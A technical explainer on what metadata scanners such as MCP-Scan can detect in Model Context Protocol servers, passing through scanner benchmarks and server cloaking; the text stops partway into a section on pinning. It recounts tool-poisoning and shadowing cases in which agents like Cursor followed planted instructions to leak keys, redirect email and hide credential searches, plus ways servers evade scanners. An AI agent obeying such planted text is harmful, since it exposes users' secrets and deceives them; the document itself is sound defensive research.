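# What scanning tool descriptions can and cannot reveal about Model Context Protocol servers

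## What does a metadata scanner read?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since added support. Before MCP, a developer who wanted a language model to query a database or send an email had to describe the tool in the prompt, parse the model's output for requests to use it, run the function and feed the result back. The developer had to repeat this work for every new application. With MCP, a service provider publishes a server once, and any application that supports MCP can use it.

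Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in June and July 2025 and found that the registries did little to vet what they listed. Someone who installs a server from such a registry runs a stranger's program and also exposes the model to a stranger's text, because the model reads the tool descriptions that the server supplies. Security scanners inspect these descriptions before the agent starts running. A metadata scan covers tool definitions and configuration, but does not assess what the tools return when they are used.

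### The basic exchange

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification divides the work among three parts. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding agent. The server is the program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on the internet. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to a server, and the host creates one client for each server.

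A support assistant at a small company might have three tools on two servers. An outside vendor runs the helpdesk server at a web address. That server's `read_ticket` tool returns the text of a customer's ticket, and its `lookup_customer` tool returns the customer's record. The mail server is a small program on the company's own machine, and its only tool is `send_email`. The assistant's host therefore runs two clients, one for each server.

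The exchange begins when each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition for every tool it offers. For `read_ticket` the definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_ticket",
  "description": "Return the text of a support ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number of the ticket"
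      }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the parameters the tool accepts, gives their types and marks which are required. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the specification, also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations that describe how the tool behaves. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, which removed protocol sessions, every request also carries the client's identity, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

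The definitions then enter the model's context, the text the model works from. Li and Gao traced this step in OpenAI's API logs. When a user types a request, the host sends its system prompt, the tool list and the conversation history to the model. The host merges the tools of all its servers into one list, so the model receives the vendor's two definitions together with the company's own `send_email`.

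Suppose an employee now asks the assistant to answer ticket 4812. The model returns the tool name `read_ticket` and the argument to pass to that tool. The client for the helpdesk server sends these in a `tools/call` request. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse the call. The four hosts that Li and Gao examined ask for confirmation by default but offer a mode that runs tools without asking.

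The helpdesk server returns the ticket, in the customer's words, as its result. The host passes it to the model in the same context as the tool definitions and the employee's request. The model may go on to call `lookup_customer` and then `send_email`, and each call adds another result. A result can contain text, images, audio, structured data, and files or links to them. If a call fails, the result can contain an error message, which clients should pass to the model so that it can correct itself.

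### Tool poisoning

A server supplies text to the model in its tool definitions and in its tool results. Either can carry a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security research firm Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025.

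Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem on Cursor, a coding agent and one of the most widely used MCP clients. The firm built a server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine and pass their contents in a spare parameter. Cursor did so, sending the attacker's server a private login key and a file of the kind that stores credentials for other servers. The user had seen only a simplified version of the description the model received, and the dialog asking them to confirm the call did not show the full arguments.

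In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. Cursor sent the user's emails to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it works without any call to the malicious tool. The merged tool list makes this possible. In the support assistant, a poisoned definition of `read_ticket` on the vendor's server could change how the model uses `send_email` on the company's own server, and someone inspecting only the mail server would find nothing wrong.

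Li and Gao tested attacks of this kind on ten pairings of a host with a model, with five runs of each. Poisoned descriptions that targeted the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, succeeded in every run for seven pairings. The lowest success rate was 20%, for GPT-4o in the coding agent Windsurf. Gemini 2.5 Pro's displayed reasoning showed that it could recognise the planted instructions as abnormal, but it still followed them. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and Li and Gao note that five runs can show that an attack works but not how often. Regardless of the model, the hosts forwarded the tool definitions without checking them and ran whatever call came back.

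Invariant Labs had put its instructions in the description field, and most early coverage of tool poisoning focused on that field. At the end of May, Kosman (2025), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, tested in *Poison everywhere* whether other parts of the definition would work as well for an attacker. Kosman altered the Python library that generates definitions and tried four placements for the instructions in Cursor. All four have a counterpart in the `read_ticket` definition above.

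Putting text in place of a parameter's type (`string` in the example) failed because Cursor rejected the schema as invalid. When the text was in the `required` list, the model tried to act on it, but Cursor refused the call because it named an unknown parameter. Cursor accepted a nonstandard field placed next to a parameter's type, and the model followed it. The model also followed a parameter name that hinted at what the attacker wanted, even though the description was clean and nothing else was unusual.

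These are single demonstrations in one client, and they give no success rates. Cursor's own validation stopped the two that did not fully succeed. Kosman notes that the specification did not require clients to check types so strictly, so a laxer client might have let them through.

A scanner has to read the whole definition as the server returned it, including parameter names, default values, lists of permitted values and fields that no standard mentions. Parameter names are probably the hardest of these to judge. If `lookup_customer` had a parameter called `account_password`, that could be an attack or merely bad design, and the definition alone would not show which.

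### How MCP-Scan works

Ten days after its disclosure, Invariant Labs released a scanner for the problem. The program in Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) is a command-line tool that runs only when the user starts it. (It later gained a proxy mode, which inspects live traffic and is a different kind of control.)

MCP-Scan first searches the machine for the configuration files where hosts list their servers, such as Cursor's `mcp.json`. Each entry gives either the web address of a remote server or the command that starts a local one, and some entries also hold credentials. On the support assistant's machine, the scanner would find an address for the helpdesk server and a command for the mail server.

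It then connects to each server as a client would and retrieves the tool definitions. To connect to a local server, it runs the command in the configuration file, so a malicious program could do damage before the scanner reads any definitions. Snyk, the software security company that now owns the scanner, warns users about this step and advises them to scan unfamiliar configurations inside a container or a virtual machine. In an interactive scan, the current tool asks for consent before it starts each local server.

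The scanner then classifies the text. MCP-Scan runs some checks on the user's machine and sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant's online service, where models trained to detect malicious instructions check them. The launch announcement mentions sending only names and descriptions, and Kosman's results seven weeks later showed why classifying those alone is not enough.

The scanner also checks whether a definition on one server refers to a tool on another, which is a sign of shadowing. For example, it would flag the vendor's description of `read_ticket` if it mentioned `send_email`. An honest vendor might have a reason to refer to another server's tool, so a person needs to read any flagged description. An `inspect` command prints the descriptions for that purpose.

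Finally, MCP-Scan stores a hash of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes when the text it covers changes. On the next run, it computes a new hash and reports any difference. Storing the hash of an approved definition to detect later changes is called pinning. Pinning is meant to catch rug pulls, which are harmful changes made to a tool or server after the user approved it. How well it works depends on what the hash covers and when the next comparison happens.

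### Scanners in current use

Snyk announced its acquisition of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025 (Snyk, 2025). MCP-Scan is now called Snyk Agent Scan, though the *snyk-agent-scan* listing in Homebrew, a widely used software catalogue, still gives the former name.

Besides tools, the scanner now reads a server's prompts (ready-made templates) and resources (pieces of data). It also reads agent skills, which are instruction files that teach an agent a task and need not involve MCP. The first package Snyk released under the new name listed checks for prompt injection, tool poisoning, tool shadowing and "toxic flows", which are combinations of tools that could together let hostile text in and private data out. It also listed the use of hashing to detect changes.

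From version 0.6, the scanner reports scored risk indicators instead of its earlier issue codes, according to Snyk's newest documentation, which the chat application TypingMind reproduces on its page *Snyk Agent Scan*. The indicators cover prompt injection, exposure to untrusted or private data, destructive capabilities and malicious skills. After removing secrets, the scanner sends Snyk the server configurations and signatures as well as the tool names and descriptions. An option that once set how many checks to run on each server remains in the program but no longer does anything.

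A scan can be useful even when every server is honest. The support assistant has one tool that brings in text from strangers, another that opens customer records and a third that sends messages externally. A scanner can recognise that combination from the tool definitions alone, even if they contain no malicious text. That does not show its warnings are accurate enough to act on. In April, *Agent Scan* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, rated the scanner as worth assessing and advised teams to check its false-positive rate in their own environment.

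Cisco's *MCP Scanner* is an open-source alternative. It reads tools, prompts, resources and the general instructions that a server can supply to the model. It examines them using up to three methods: YARA rules (a pattern-matching format common in malware detection), a language model acting as judge, and Cisco's own online service. It can also work offline on saved copies of the definitions, without contacting the server.

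The same program has an optional code scan, which Cisco describes as comparing a tool's documented behavior with what its source code does. The scanner traces how data moves through the code, and a language model then judges whether, for example, an outgoing network connection fits the tool's stated purpose. This could expose a `send_email` tool that secretly copies every message to a third party, even if nothing in its definition looked suspicious. The scan needs the source code, which the support company has for the mail server on its own machine but probably not for the vendor's helpdesk server.

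Li and Gao built a research scanner, MCPInspect, that likewise reads both definitions and code before a user installs a server. Among servers from four of their registries, it found 833 with exploitable flaws in the code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. These counts depend on what MCPInspect could detect, but they suggest that in mid-2025 ordinary programming flaws, which a metadata scan does not look for, were far more common than poisoned definitions.

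*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 defences for MCP by the point at which they act. It classes MCP-Scan, Cisco's scanner and two similar products, MCPScan.ai and MCP-Shield, as static. Static defences analyse configurations, definitions and policies before execution and do not observe the agent at work.

### Which messages the scan covers

In the support assistant's exchange, the metadata scan covers the configuration files and the answers to `tools/list`. The scanner collects those answers over its own connection to each server. It doesn't collect the answers that the assistant's clients receive when they send their own requests later.

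The scan makes no `tools/call` requests, so it has no tool results to examine. Both Invariant Labs and Snyk state that the scanner does not store or log the contents and results of a user's tool calls. They present this as a privacy promise, but it also limits what the scan can detect. The scan also misses anything a server requests during a call, such as text from the client's model (sampling) or information from the user (elicitation).

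| Message | In the support assistant | Does the metadata scan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration entry | Address of the helpdesk server, command for the mail server | Yes |
| Answer to `tools/list` | Definitions of the three tools | Yes, as returned to the scanner |
| Host's request to the model | System prompt, merged tool list, employee's question | Only the servers' definitions |
| Model's choice and the `tools/call` that follows | `read_ticket` with the number 4812 | No |
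| Server's request for input during a call | A question to the employee or to the model | No |
| Tool result | Ticket text, customer record or error message | No |
| Later answer to `tools/list` | Definitions after the vendor updates its server | Only if someone scans again |

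## What does a clean scan show?

A clean metadata scan means that the scanner found nothing suspicious in the server's tool definitions. Users usually want to know whether the server will behave well once the agent starts calling its tools. A clean scan is only weak evidence of that, because scanners misclassify some of the text they analyze and much of what a server does never appears in that text.

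### Two servers with the same tool list

One can treat a server as a mathematical function, a rule that gives an output for every combination of inputs. The output is the message the server sends, and five inputs can affect it:

```
message = S(client, time, arguments, history, upstream data)
```

The arguments include the type of request, such as `tools/list` or `tools/call`. The history is the record of earlier calls, and upstream data is content the server fetches from elsewhere and passes on. When the support assistant calls `read_ticket` for ticket 4812, the answer depends on the ticket number, what the customer wrote and whether the customer has added anything since. An honest server's messages therefore vary too, so variation alone does not indicate an attack.

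The argument that a clean scan cannot establish good behaviour has four premises:

1. A server's messages can depend on all five inputs.
2. A metadata scan records the tool list that the server sends to one client at one time.
3. For any honest server, someone can build a malicious one that sends the same list to that client at that time and behaves differently in other circumstances.
4. The scanner bases its verdict on the list and the configuration alone.

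If the two servers also have the same configuration, the scanner receives the same input from both and cannot tell them apart.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is easy to satisfy. Suppose a dishonest vendor copies the helpdesk server and changes only the code behind `read_ticket`, so that the tool returns the ticket as before but also sends a copy to an outsider. The definition of `read_ticket` stays the same, because nothing in MCP ensures that the code that runs during a call matches the tool's description. An output schema restricts the form of a result, but not what else the tool does.

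Some scanners use a language model, whose answers can vary from run to run. Such a scanner is still equally likely to flag an honest server and its malicious copy, because it receives the same input from both. Over many such pairs, it would flag the same share of originals as copies, so it could catch 90% of the copies only by wrongly flagging 90% of the originals. A larger model or a human expert reading the same list would face the same limit.

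A scanner can avoid this limit by examining something besides the tool list, and the fourth premise then no longer holds. Cisco's optional code scan, for example, might find the altered `read_ticket` code. But the same argument then applies to whatever the wider scan leaves out. Two servers can have the same tool list and source code and still pass on different upstream data. Users of a remote server usually cannot confirm that it runs the published code. A scanner that calls the tools observes more of the server's behaviour, but only for the arguments and circumstances it tries.

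*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its developers similarly argue that different weaknesses call for different kinds of evidence and that some appear only when a system is running. The scanner can now audit an MCP server by reading its source code or by testing it live.

A malicious server can have an innocent tool list, but this doesn't mean that most do. If every attacker put hostile instructions in a tool description, a good enough scanner could catch nearly all of them. Tests on malicious servers show that scanners miss some because they misclassify hostile text in the tool list, and others because the list contains no hostile text. The cause matters because better models or rules can reduce only the first kind of miss.

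### Tests on malicious servers

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided attacks by malicious servers into 12 classes, according to the part of the server that carries the attack. They wrote a program that assembled servers from a stock of harmful and harmless parts, and used it to produce 120 malicious servers, ten for each class. They ran two scanners, MCP-Scan and AI-Infra-Guard, on all of them. They counted a detection only if the scanner reported the attack itself, not an unrelated weakness.

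MCP-Scan flagged 4 of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It could not detect most of the other attacks because they were in program code, tool results and other places it did not inspect. But it also made classification errors, missing at least six of the ten servers in the tool-definition class even though it was built to check tool definitions.

AI-Infra-Guard also read configuration files and source code, using GPT-4o as its model. It did better, but its results were very uneven:

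| Part of the server that carried the attack | Servers AI-Infra-Guard caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Server name, description and other metadata | 0 |
| Configuration | 8 |
| Startup code | 10 |
| Tool definitions | 4 |
| Tool code | 7 |
| Tool results | 2 |
| Resource descriptions | 0 |
| Resource code | 10 |
| Resource contents | 7 |
| Prompt descriptions | 5 |
| Prompt code | 10 |

In the remaining class, where the attack was in the text that a prompt template produces, Zhao and colleagues describe the scanner's performance as weak. (Their discussion also names prompt descriptions as a strong class and leaves out prompt code. Their table shows the reverse, so they probably confused the two labels.)

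AI-Infra-Guard caught 37 of 40 servers in the four classes with attacks in code, but 9 of 40 in the four with attacks in names and descriptions, although it had access to that text. GPT-4o recognised malicious commands much more reliably than misleading sentences. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and a current one might well do better on the descriptions.

The figure of 4 in 120 depends on the mix of servers tested, so it doesn't estimate how often MCP-Scan catches malicious servers in the real world. Zhao and colleagues gave each class the same number of servers, but real attackers have no reason to spread their efforts so evenly. If all 120 servers had carried poisoned tool definitions and MCP-Scan had caught four in every ten, it would have caught 48. With no poisoned definitions in the set, it would presumably have caught none.

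The ten servers in a class were not ten independent attacks. For instance, the program had only five malicious launch commands, so some of the servers with harmful configurations must have shared one. The test also included no benign servers, so it can't measure the rate of false alarms.

A newer paper, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests a current scanner and includes harmless sessions. The researchers altered the source code of 31 real third-party servers to imitate compromised software packages, producing 82 malicious variants. Some secretly logged requests or read credential files during ordinary calls, while others put instructions in tool results. In 52 of the variants, the tool list was byte-for-byte identical to the original. These 52 are working examples of the malicious copy in the argument above, and no set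 of rules for reading tool lists could have detected them.

King and colleagues ran version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner on the tool lists from sessions with these servers, where a session is one run of an agent on one task. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 others, much the same result as flagging sessions at random.

The test may understate how well the scanner works in practice, for two reasons. First, King and colleagues used only its pattern-matching rules, with the language model and the online service switched off. Those rules match particular phrases from published attacks, but the poisoned descriptions in the test contained the same demands in different words. A language model might have recognised some of them. Second, some of the 1,140 other sessions included a tampered server whose attack did not take effect, so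 a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct detections of poisoned descriptions.

King and colleagues also trained detectors on evidence from the sessions. One combined the tool list and the agent's transcript with a record of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It flagged 92.2% of the sessions with a successful attack and 3.8% of the others. It had the advantage of training on sessions from the same collection, and it could judge a session only after it ended. Still, it caught 566 of the 615 attack sessions that the scanner had missed, so there was evidence of those attacks outside the tool list.

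### False alarms and disagreement

A scanner's false alarms also affect how informative a clean result is. A scanner that flags many honest servers can, in principle, make a clean result more informative, but only if it flags an even larger share of malicious ones. Many false alarms have nothing to do with malice. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which compares a vulnerability detector of that name with older tools, reports that MCPSafetyScanner often treated ordinary abilities, such as access to files or processes, as evidence of compromise, even though a file-management server needs access to files to work.

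In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them ready to run and test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

Because nearly every server triggers alarms, anyone who wants to install one has to learn to dismiss them, and may dismiss a genuine warning too. Scanners also disagree, partly because they look for different things, so the meaning of "clean" depends on the scanner and its settings. AppSec Santa, a website about application security tools, ran MCP-Scan and Cisco's scanner on 33 servers and presented the results as a comparison of coverage, not a ranking by accuracy.

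Language models can reduce both kinds of error, but a model that judges a tool description also reads any instructions in it, and an attacker can write those instructions to target the scanner. Yang and colleagues therefore designed AI-Infra-Guard to treat everything it analyses as untrusted.

### How much a clean result lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much a user could learn from a reasonably good scanner. Suppose that 1% of servers are malicious and that 30% of those show some sign of it in their metadata. The scanner catches 90% of the servers that show a sign and wrongly flags 5% of good servers.

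Out of 10,000 servers, 100 are then malicious and 9,900 are good. Of the malicious servers, 30 have visible signs, and the scanner catches 27 of them. The other 73 pass. The scanner wrongly flags 495 good servers and passes 9,405. A user who picks one of the servers that passed faces this risk:

```
73 / (73 + 9,405) = 0.77%
```

The clean scan has lowered the risk from 1% to about 0.77%. (This assumes that the scanner never flags a malicious server with innocent metadata. If it flagged such servers by accident at the same 5% rate as good ones, the risk would be 0.73%.)

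Improving the scanner would make surprisingly little difference. A perfect scanner, which caught all 30 servers with visible signs and never flagged a good one, would leave 70 malicious servers among 9,970, a risk of 0.70%. The share of malicious servers with visible signs matters much more. The following results keep the other assumptions as they were:

| Malicious servers with signs in their metadata | Malicious servers that pass, out of 100 | Risk after a clean scan |
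|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 0.96% |
| 30% | 73 | 0.77% |
| 60% | 46 | 0.49% |
| 90% | 19 | 0.20% |

Nobody knows what share of malicious servers change the tool list. In the set that King and colleagues built, 30 of the 82 malicious variants (37%) did, but that proportion reflects the attacks they chose to write. There are too few real cases to estimate it from. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had publicly disclosed only a handful of malicious MCP servers by April 2026.

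Huang and colleagues' results hint at how common such servers are. Their detector, Connor, found two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces. Connor checks a server's configuration for malicious commands and infers what each tool is supposed to do. It then calls the tools in a simulated host and checks for behaviour that departs from that purpose. On a test set built around 114 malicious servers that the researchers had written, it achieved an F1 score of 94.6%. F1 combines the share of malicious servers that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

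That is about 0.12%, and the true figure could be higher, since Connor may have missed some malicious servers. If 0.12% of servers were malicious and the other assumptions stayed the same, a clean scan would lower the risk to about 0.09%. The risk to someone installing a single server would be small with or without the scan, mostly because so few servers would be malicious, and a clean result would add very little reassurance.

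An alarm is more informative than a clean result. In the original example, the scanner flags 522 servers, of which 27 are malicious, so an alarm raises the probability that a server is malicious from 1% to about 5%. That is a good reason to read the definition before installing the server, even though about 18 of every 19 alarms are false. If only 0.12% of servers were malicious, about 1 alarm in 155 would be genuine, and few users would keep investigating alarms for long.

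### The case for scanning anyway

Scanning is cheap. Even AI-Infra-Guard, which Zhao and colleagues considered slow and costly, took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server in their test. It's hard to think of a reason to skip a scan before giving a stranger's server access to customer records, as long as the user runs the scan in isolation and doesn't treat a clean result as approval.

Scans also catch attackers who make little effort to hide. AI-Infra-Guard detected all ten servers with malicious startup code. A careless attacker may well copy a published example that a pattern-matching rule already covers. The calculation above also leaves out deterrence. If a registry scanned every server before listing it, some attackers might give up, and the share of malicious servers would fall even for users who never ran a scan.

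Those who persist would have to give up some useful methods. A poisoned description can work without any call to the malicious server, as in Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment. Hostile tool code has to wait until the agent calls that tool, and so do hostile instructions in its result. An attacker who moves from descriptions to code or results therefore has to offer something that the agent will actually use. (Startup code on a local server is an exception, because it runs as soon as the host launches the server.)

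It is less clear how much this hinders a determined attacker. Zhao and colleagues' program could produce servers for all 12 classes of attack at almost no cost once they had written the parts. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, can also run the same public scanners before releasing a server. Widespread scanning could therefore reduce the share of malicious servers with visible signs. If that share fell from 30% to 10%, the risk after a clean scan in the example would rise from 0.77% to 0.96%, even though the scanner was no worse.

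Attackers who moved away from tool definitions would also face fewer defences elsewhere in the system. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that most existing defences protect tools, while few cover how the host coordinates its servers, the network connection or the supply chain through which users obtain servers.

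## Can a server treat the scanner and the agent differently?

A server generates its response to each `tools/list` request when the request arrives. The helpdesk vendor's server could therefore send a scanner a clean definition of `read_ticket` and send the support assistant a poisoned one a minute later. To do this deliberately, it would have to tell the two callers apart, which it can do in several ways.

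### What a server can learn about its caller

The most obvious clue is the client's name. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the current specification, clients should send their name and version with every request unless configured not to. They must also send the protocol version and their capabilities, such as whether they can ask the user a question. Before the July revision, clients sent these details once, when they connected. Servers could already recognise callers then, but now they can do so on each request without storing details from earlier ones.

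Nobody verifies the client's name. The specification provides the name for display, logging and debugging, and advises servers not to change their behaviour because of it. A malicious server can ignore that advice, but a scanner can also omit its name or give the name of an ordinary client. A scanner can't omit its capabilities, because servers must reject any request that leaves them out. Even an honest server may respond differently depending on the capabilities declared, since it must return an error if a tool needs one that the client hasn't declared. A command-line scanner may well declare fewer capabilities than a full chat program.

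If a remote server requires a login, it can also identify the account making each request. The support assistant uses the company's account, while an outside researcher has a different one or none. The server receives the network address of each request too, and a data centre's address looks different from an office's. A local program such as the mail server can instead inspect the machine it runs on, and the kind of container in which Snyk advises users to scan may look quite unlike an employee's laptop.

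Finally, callers differ in what they request. A metadata scanner lists the tools and often never calls one. Ordinary clients also vary. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed protocol sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it. A list request with no call after it doesn't prove the caller is a scanner, since an employee might open the assistant and never ask about a ticket. But a malicious server loses little by behaving well towards a caller that never uses its tools.

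### Selective content on the web

There seems to be no public report of an MCP server singling out scanners by name, account or address. The closest evidence comes from the web, where showing different content to different visitors is an established practice called cloaking.

*A Whole New World* (2025) describes three common forms of cloaking. A site can read the identification string that a visitor's browser sends. It can check the visitor's address against a list of addresses belonging to security companies and data centres, then show those visitors a harmless page and home users a malicious one. It can also check whether the visitor runs the page's JavaScript, which some automated crawlers don't. The paper applies cloaking to AI agents. A site that recognises an agent can serve it a page containing instructions that human visitors never see.

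Agents can be difficult to recognise on the web. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to fingerprint browsing agents, notes that many use a browser based on Chromium (the open-source core of Google Chrome) and so send a generic identification string. Some also don't announce themselves as agents. They look like people if a site checks only their IP address and identification string.

MCP makes it easier for an attacker to identify clients because the protocol encourages them to give their names. But a cloaking website has to distinguish agents from people, while a malicious MCP server has the harder task of distinguishing a scanner from an agent when both may use the same client library. The web evidence makes selective MCP servers plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

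### Waiting for a call

A server can treat the scanner and the agent differently by waiting for something that scanners rarely do, so it doesn't need to identify its caller. Researchers have found an MCP server in the wild that does this.

In August, Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, described an active campaign to spread a malicious server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. The server was named productivity-suite, and its stated purpose was to format and summarise text. After a client made three tool calls, the server began to return different metadata. The new metadata contained instructions for the agent to search for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user.

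A scanner that only lists tools would have received the harmless version, but one that made three calls and then requested the list again could have received the poisoned version. The malicious instructions were also in the server's code from the start, so someone reading it could in principle have found them.

*MCPShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, describes a test server that offers weather alerts and forecasts. The server works as expected at first, then switches to malicious code at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. Its tool list still looks harmless, so requesting the list again would not reveal the switch. If the switch is equally likely at each of those 11 calls, a tester who made ten calls would reach it about 55% of the time, and would still have to notice that something was wrong.

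Harm can also depend on the arguments of a call. In that case, even the intended victim's own client sees nothing unusual until someone supplies the right ones. The helpdesk server could use any of these conditions:

| Harm depends on | Example on the helpdesk server | What a tester would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | `read_ticket` has a poisoned definition only for the support company's account | Request the list from that account |
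| Arguments | `lookup_customer` leaks the record of one particular customer | Look up that customer and detect the leak |
| Call history | The definition of `read_ticket` changes after 50 calls | Make 50 calls, then request the list again |

The server could treat the scanner and the assistant differently under the second and third conditions, even if both used the same account, address and client name.

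### Innocent reasons for a difference

An honest server can give two callers different lists of tools. Model Context Protocol's rules for tools let a server vary its list according to the authorization a request carries. For example, a junior employee's account might get `read_ticket` but not `lookup_customer`. Alexander mentions that a list can also change when a user's plan changes, so a customer on a cheaper plan might get fewer tools. Neither document discusses regions, but a vendor might withhold a customer-records tool from accounts in countries with stricter privacy laws.

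Software updates cause differences too. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the new revision allows any request to go to any running copy of a server. If two identical requests arrive a second apart while the vendor is installing an update, one could reach an old copy and the other a new one.

The specification forbids a server's tool list from differing between connections or changing as a side effect of other requests. Before July, a database server was allowed to leave its query tools off the list until the agent had called a tool to connect to a database. Alexander gives this as an example of what the revision no longer permits. A server that uses the revised version breaks the rules if it changes its list after each new caller's third call, whatever the new text contains. A server that still uses an older version could have an innocent reason for the change.

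Servers also declare whether a list is the same for everyone ("public") or belongs to one authorization context ("private"), according to *Caching hints*, a guide to Model Context Protocol's Python library. If two accounts request a list marked public at the same time and receive different text, the vendor should have to explain why. But the library marks lists as private unless the developer chooses otherwise, so this label will often be of little help.

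Permissions can easily explain a missing tool, but they are a much weaker explanation if two accounts with the same permissions receive different descriptions of `read_ticket`, especially if only one description mentions `send_email`.

### Comparing what different callers receive

A tester can check whether a server gives different callers different tool definitions by requesting the tool list under several identities and comparing the results. Changing the account, network and client name one at a time helps identify the cause of any difference. Sending the requests close together makes it less likely that the definitions simply changed between them, and repeating the requests later can rule out an update that was in progress. Servers should return their tools in a consistent order, which makes the lists easier to compare.

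Comparing what a server sends to different callers can expose hostile text that a classifier would pass. The tester doesn't need to recognise an instruction as malicious to see that one caller received it and another did not.

The number of identities needed depends on how widely the server shows the harmful version. Suppose it shows that version to 5% of identities, chosen at random. Each probe then has a 95% chance of receiving the harmless version, and the probability that at least one of 20 independent probes receives the harmful one is:

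```
1 - 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

Twenty probes would therefore miss the harmful version about 36% of the time. The same calculation for other shares shows how quickly the work grows:

| Identities shown the harmful version | Found by 20 probes | Found by 100 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |
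| One customer's account only | 0% | 0% | Outside probes never find it |

These figures assume that the probes are independent, which is hard to achieve. If the server chooses by network address, 20 accounts on one office network count as a single probe, with a 5% chance of success. Repeating a request under the same identity adds nothing if the server always gives that identity the same version.

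The last row matters most to a company that someone might target individually. Outside surveys can cover many servers, but they can't connect as a particular customer. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) collected candidate addresses from two cybersecurity search engines, sent each one an MCP handshake request, and recorded the capabilities and authentication behaviour of the servers that answered. This kind of survey could not reveal a definition that the helpdesk server showed only to the support company's account.

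The support company can check for that itself by recording the list that its assistant's client receives in ordinary use, with the client's usual account and network address. A separate scanner on the same machine would imitate those conditions less exactly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a host may pass only some of the metadata to the model, so recording what the host sends to the model is better still.

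The company also needs a list to compare with the recorded one, such as another customer's or one from a second account with the same permissions. If the permissions differ, the company can still compare the definitions of the tools that both accounts receive. Without a comparison, it has to rely on a scanner or a person to recognise hostile text, but they will at least be reading the text the agent received.

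### Testing the tools themselves

Comparing lists can't reveal harm that appears only when a tool receives particular arguments. A tester has to call the tools to find it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, an audit program that does this automatically. It plants recognisable values in files, environment variables and tool arguments, runs the server, and checks whether those values appear in output that a model would read.

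SandScope chooses arguments from the tool's input schema. It puts a marker in a text field, a small constant in a numeric field and the first permitted value in a field with a fixed set of options. To avoid damage, it skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest actions such as deleting or deploying.

Tan and colleagues tried it on 100 repositories of MCP code and completed basic runs for 35. They then used the schemas to guide another run of 33 of those, and found planted values in the output of 12. A benign tool can also repeat its argument in an error message or return a file it was asked to read, so the 12 aren't necessarily malicious.

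Besides its low completion rate, the method is limited by the arguments it chooses. Because `ticket_id` in `read_ticket` is a text field, SandScope would fill it with a marker that matches no real ticket. The server would probably return an error, and any code triggered by a particular ticket would never run. The support assistant's ordinary work involves a login, realistic data, several turns of interaction and actions with side effects, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious approach can miss behaviour that requires any of these.

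The company could do better with a test account and copies of real tickets, but it would still have to open a ticket that makes the server misbehave. If only one of 5,000 tickets did, a tester who opened 20 at random would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

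## How long does a scan result stay valid?

A scan result describes a server as it was when the scanner connected. If the helpdesk vendor releases an update an hour later, the support assistant will be using a version of the server that nobody has scanned. Whether the old result still applies depends on what the vendor changed, and some changes are much easier to detect than others.

### What can change after approval

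Invariant Labs designed MCP-Scan to catch rug pulls in tool descriptions, but a server can also turn harmful while its descriptions stay the same. It helps to separate three changes, because different checks detect them:

- The definition changes. The vendor's server starts to return a `read_ticket` description that contains a hostile instruction.
- The code changes behind the same definition. The description of `read_ticket` stays as it was, but the tool starts copying tickets to an outsider.
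- The endpoint moves behind the same name. The registry still lists the helpdesk server under its old name, but the address now leads to a different host.

Honest vendors also make all of these changes when they reword descriptions, fix bugs or move to cheaper hosting. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a detected change is harmful.

### How pinning works

Pinning detects changes to definitions. For `read_ticket` it works like this:

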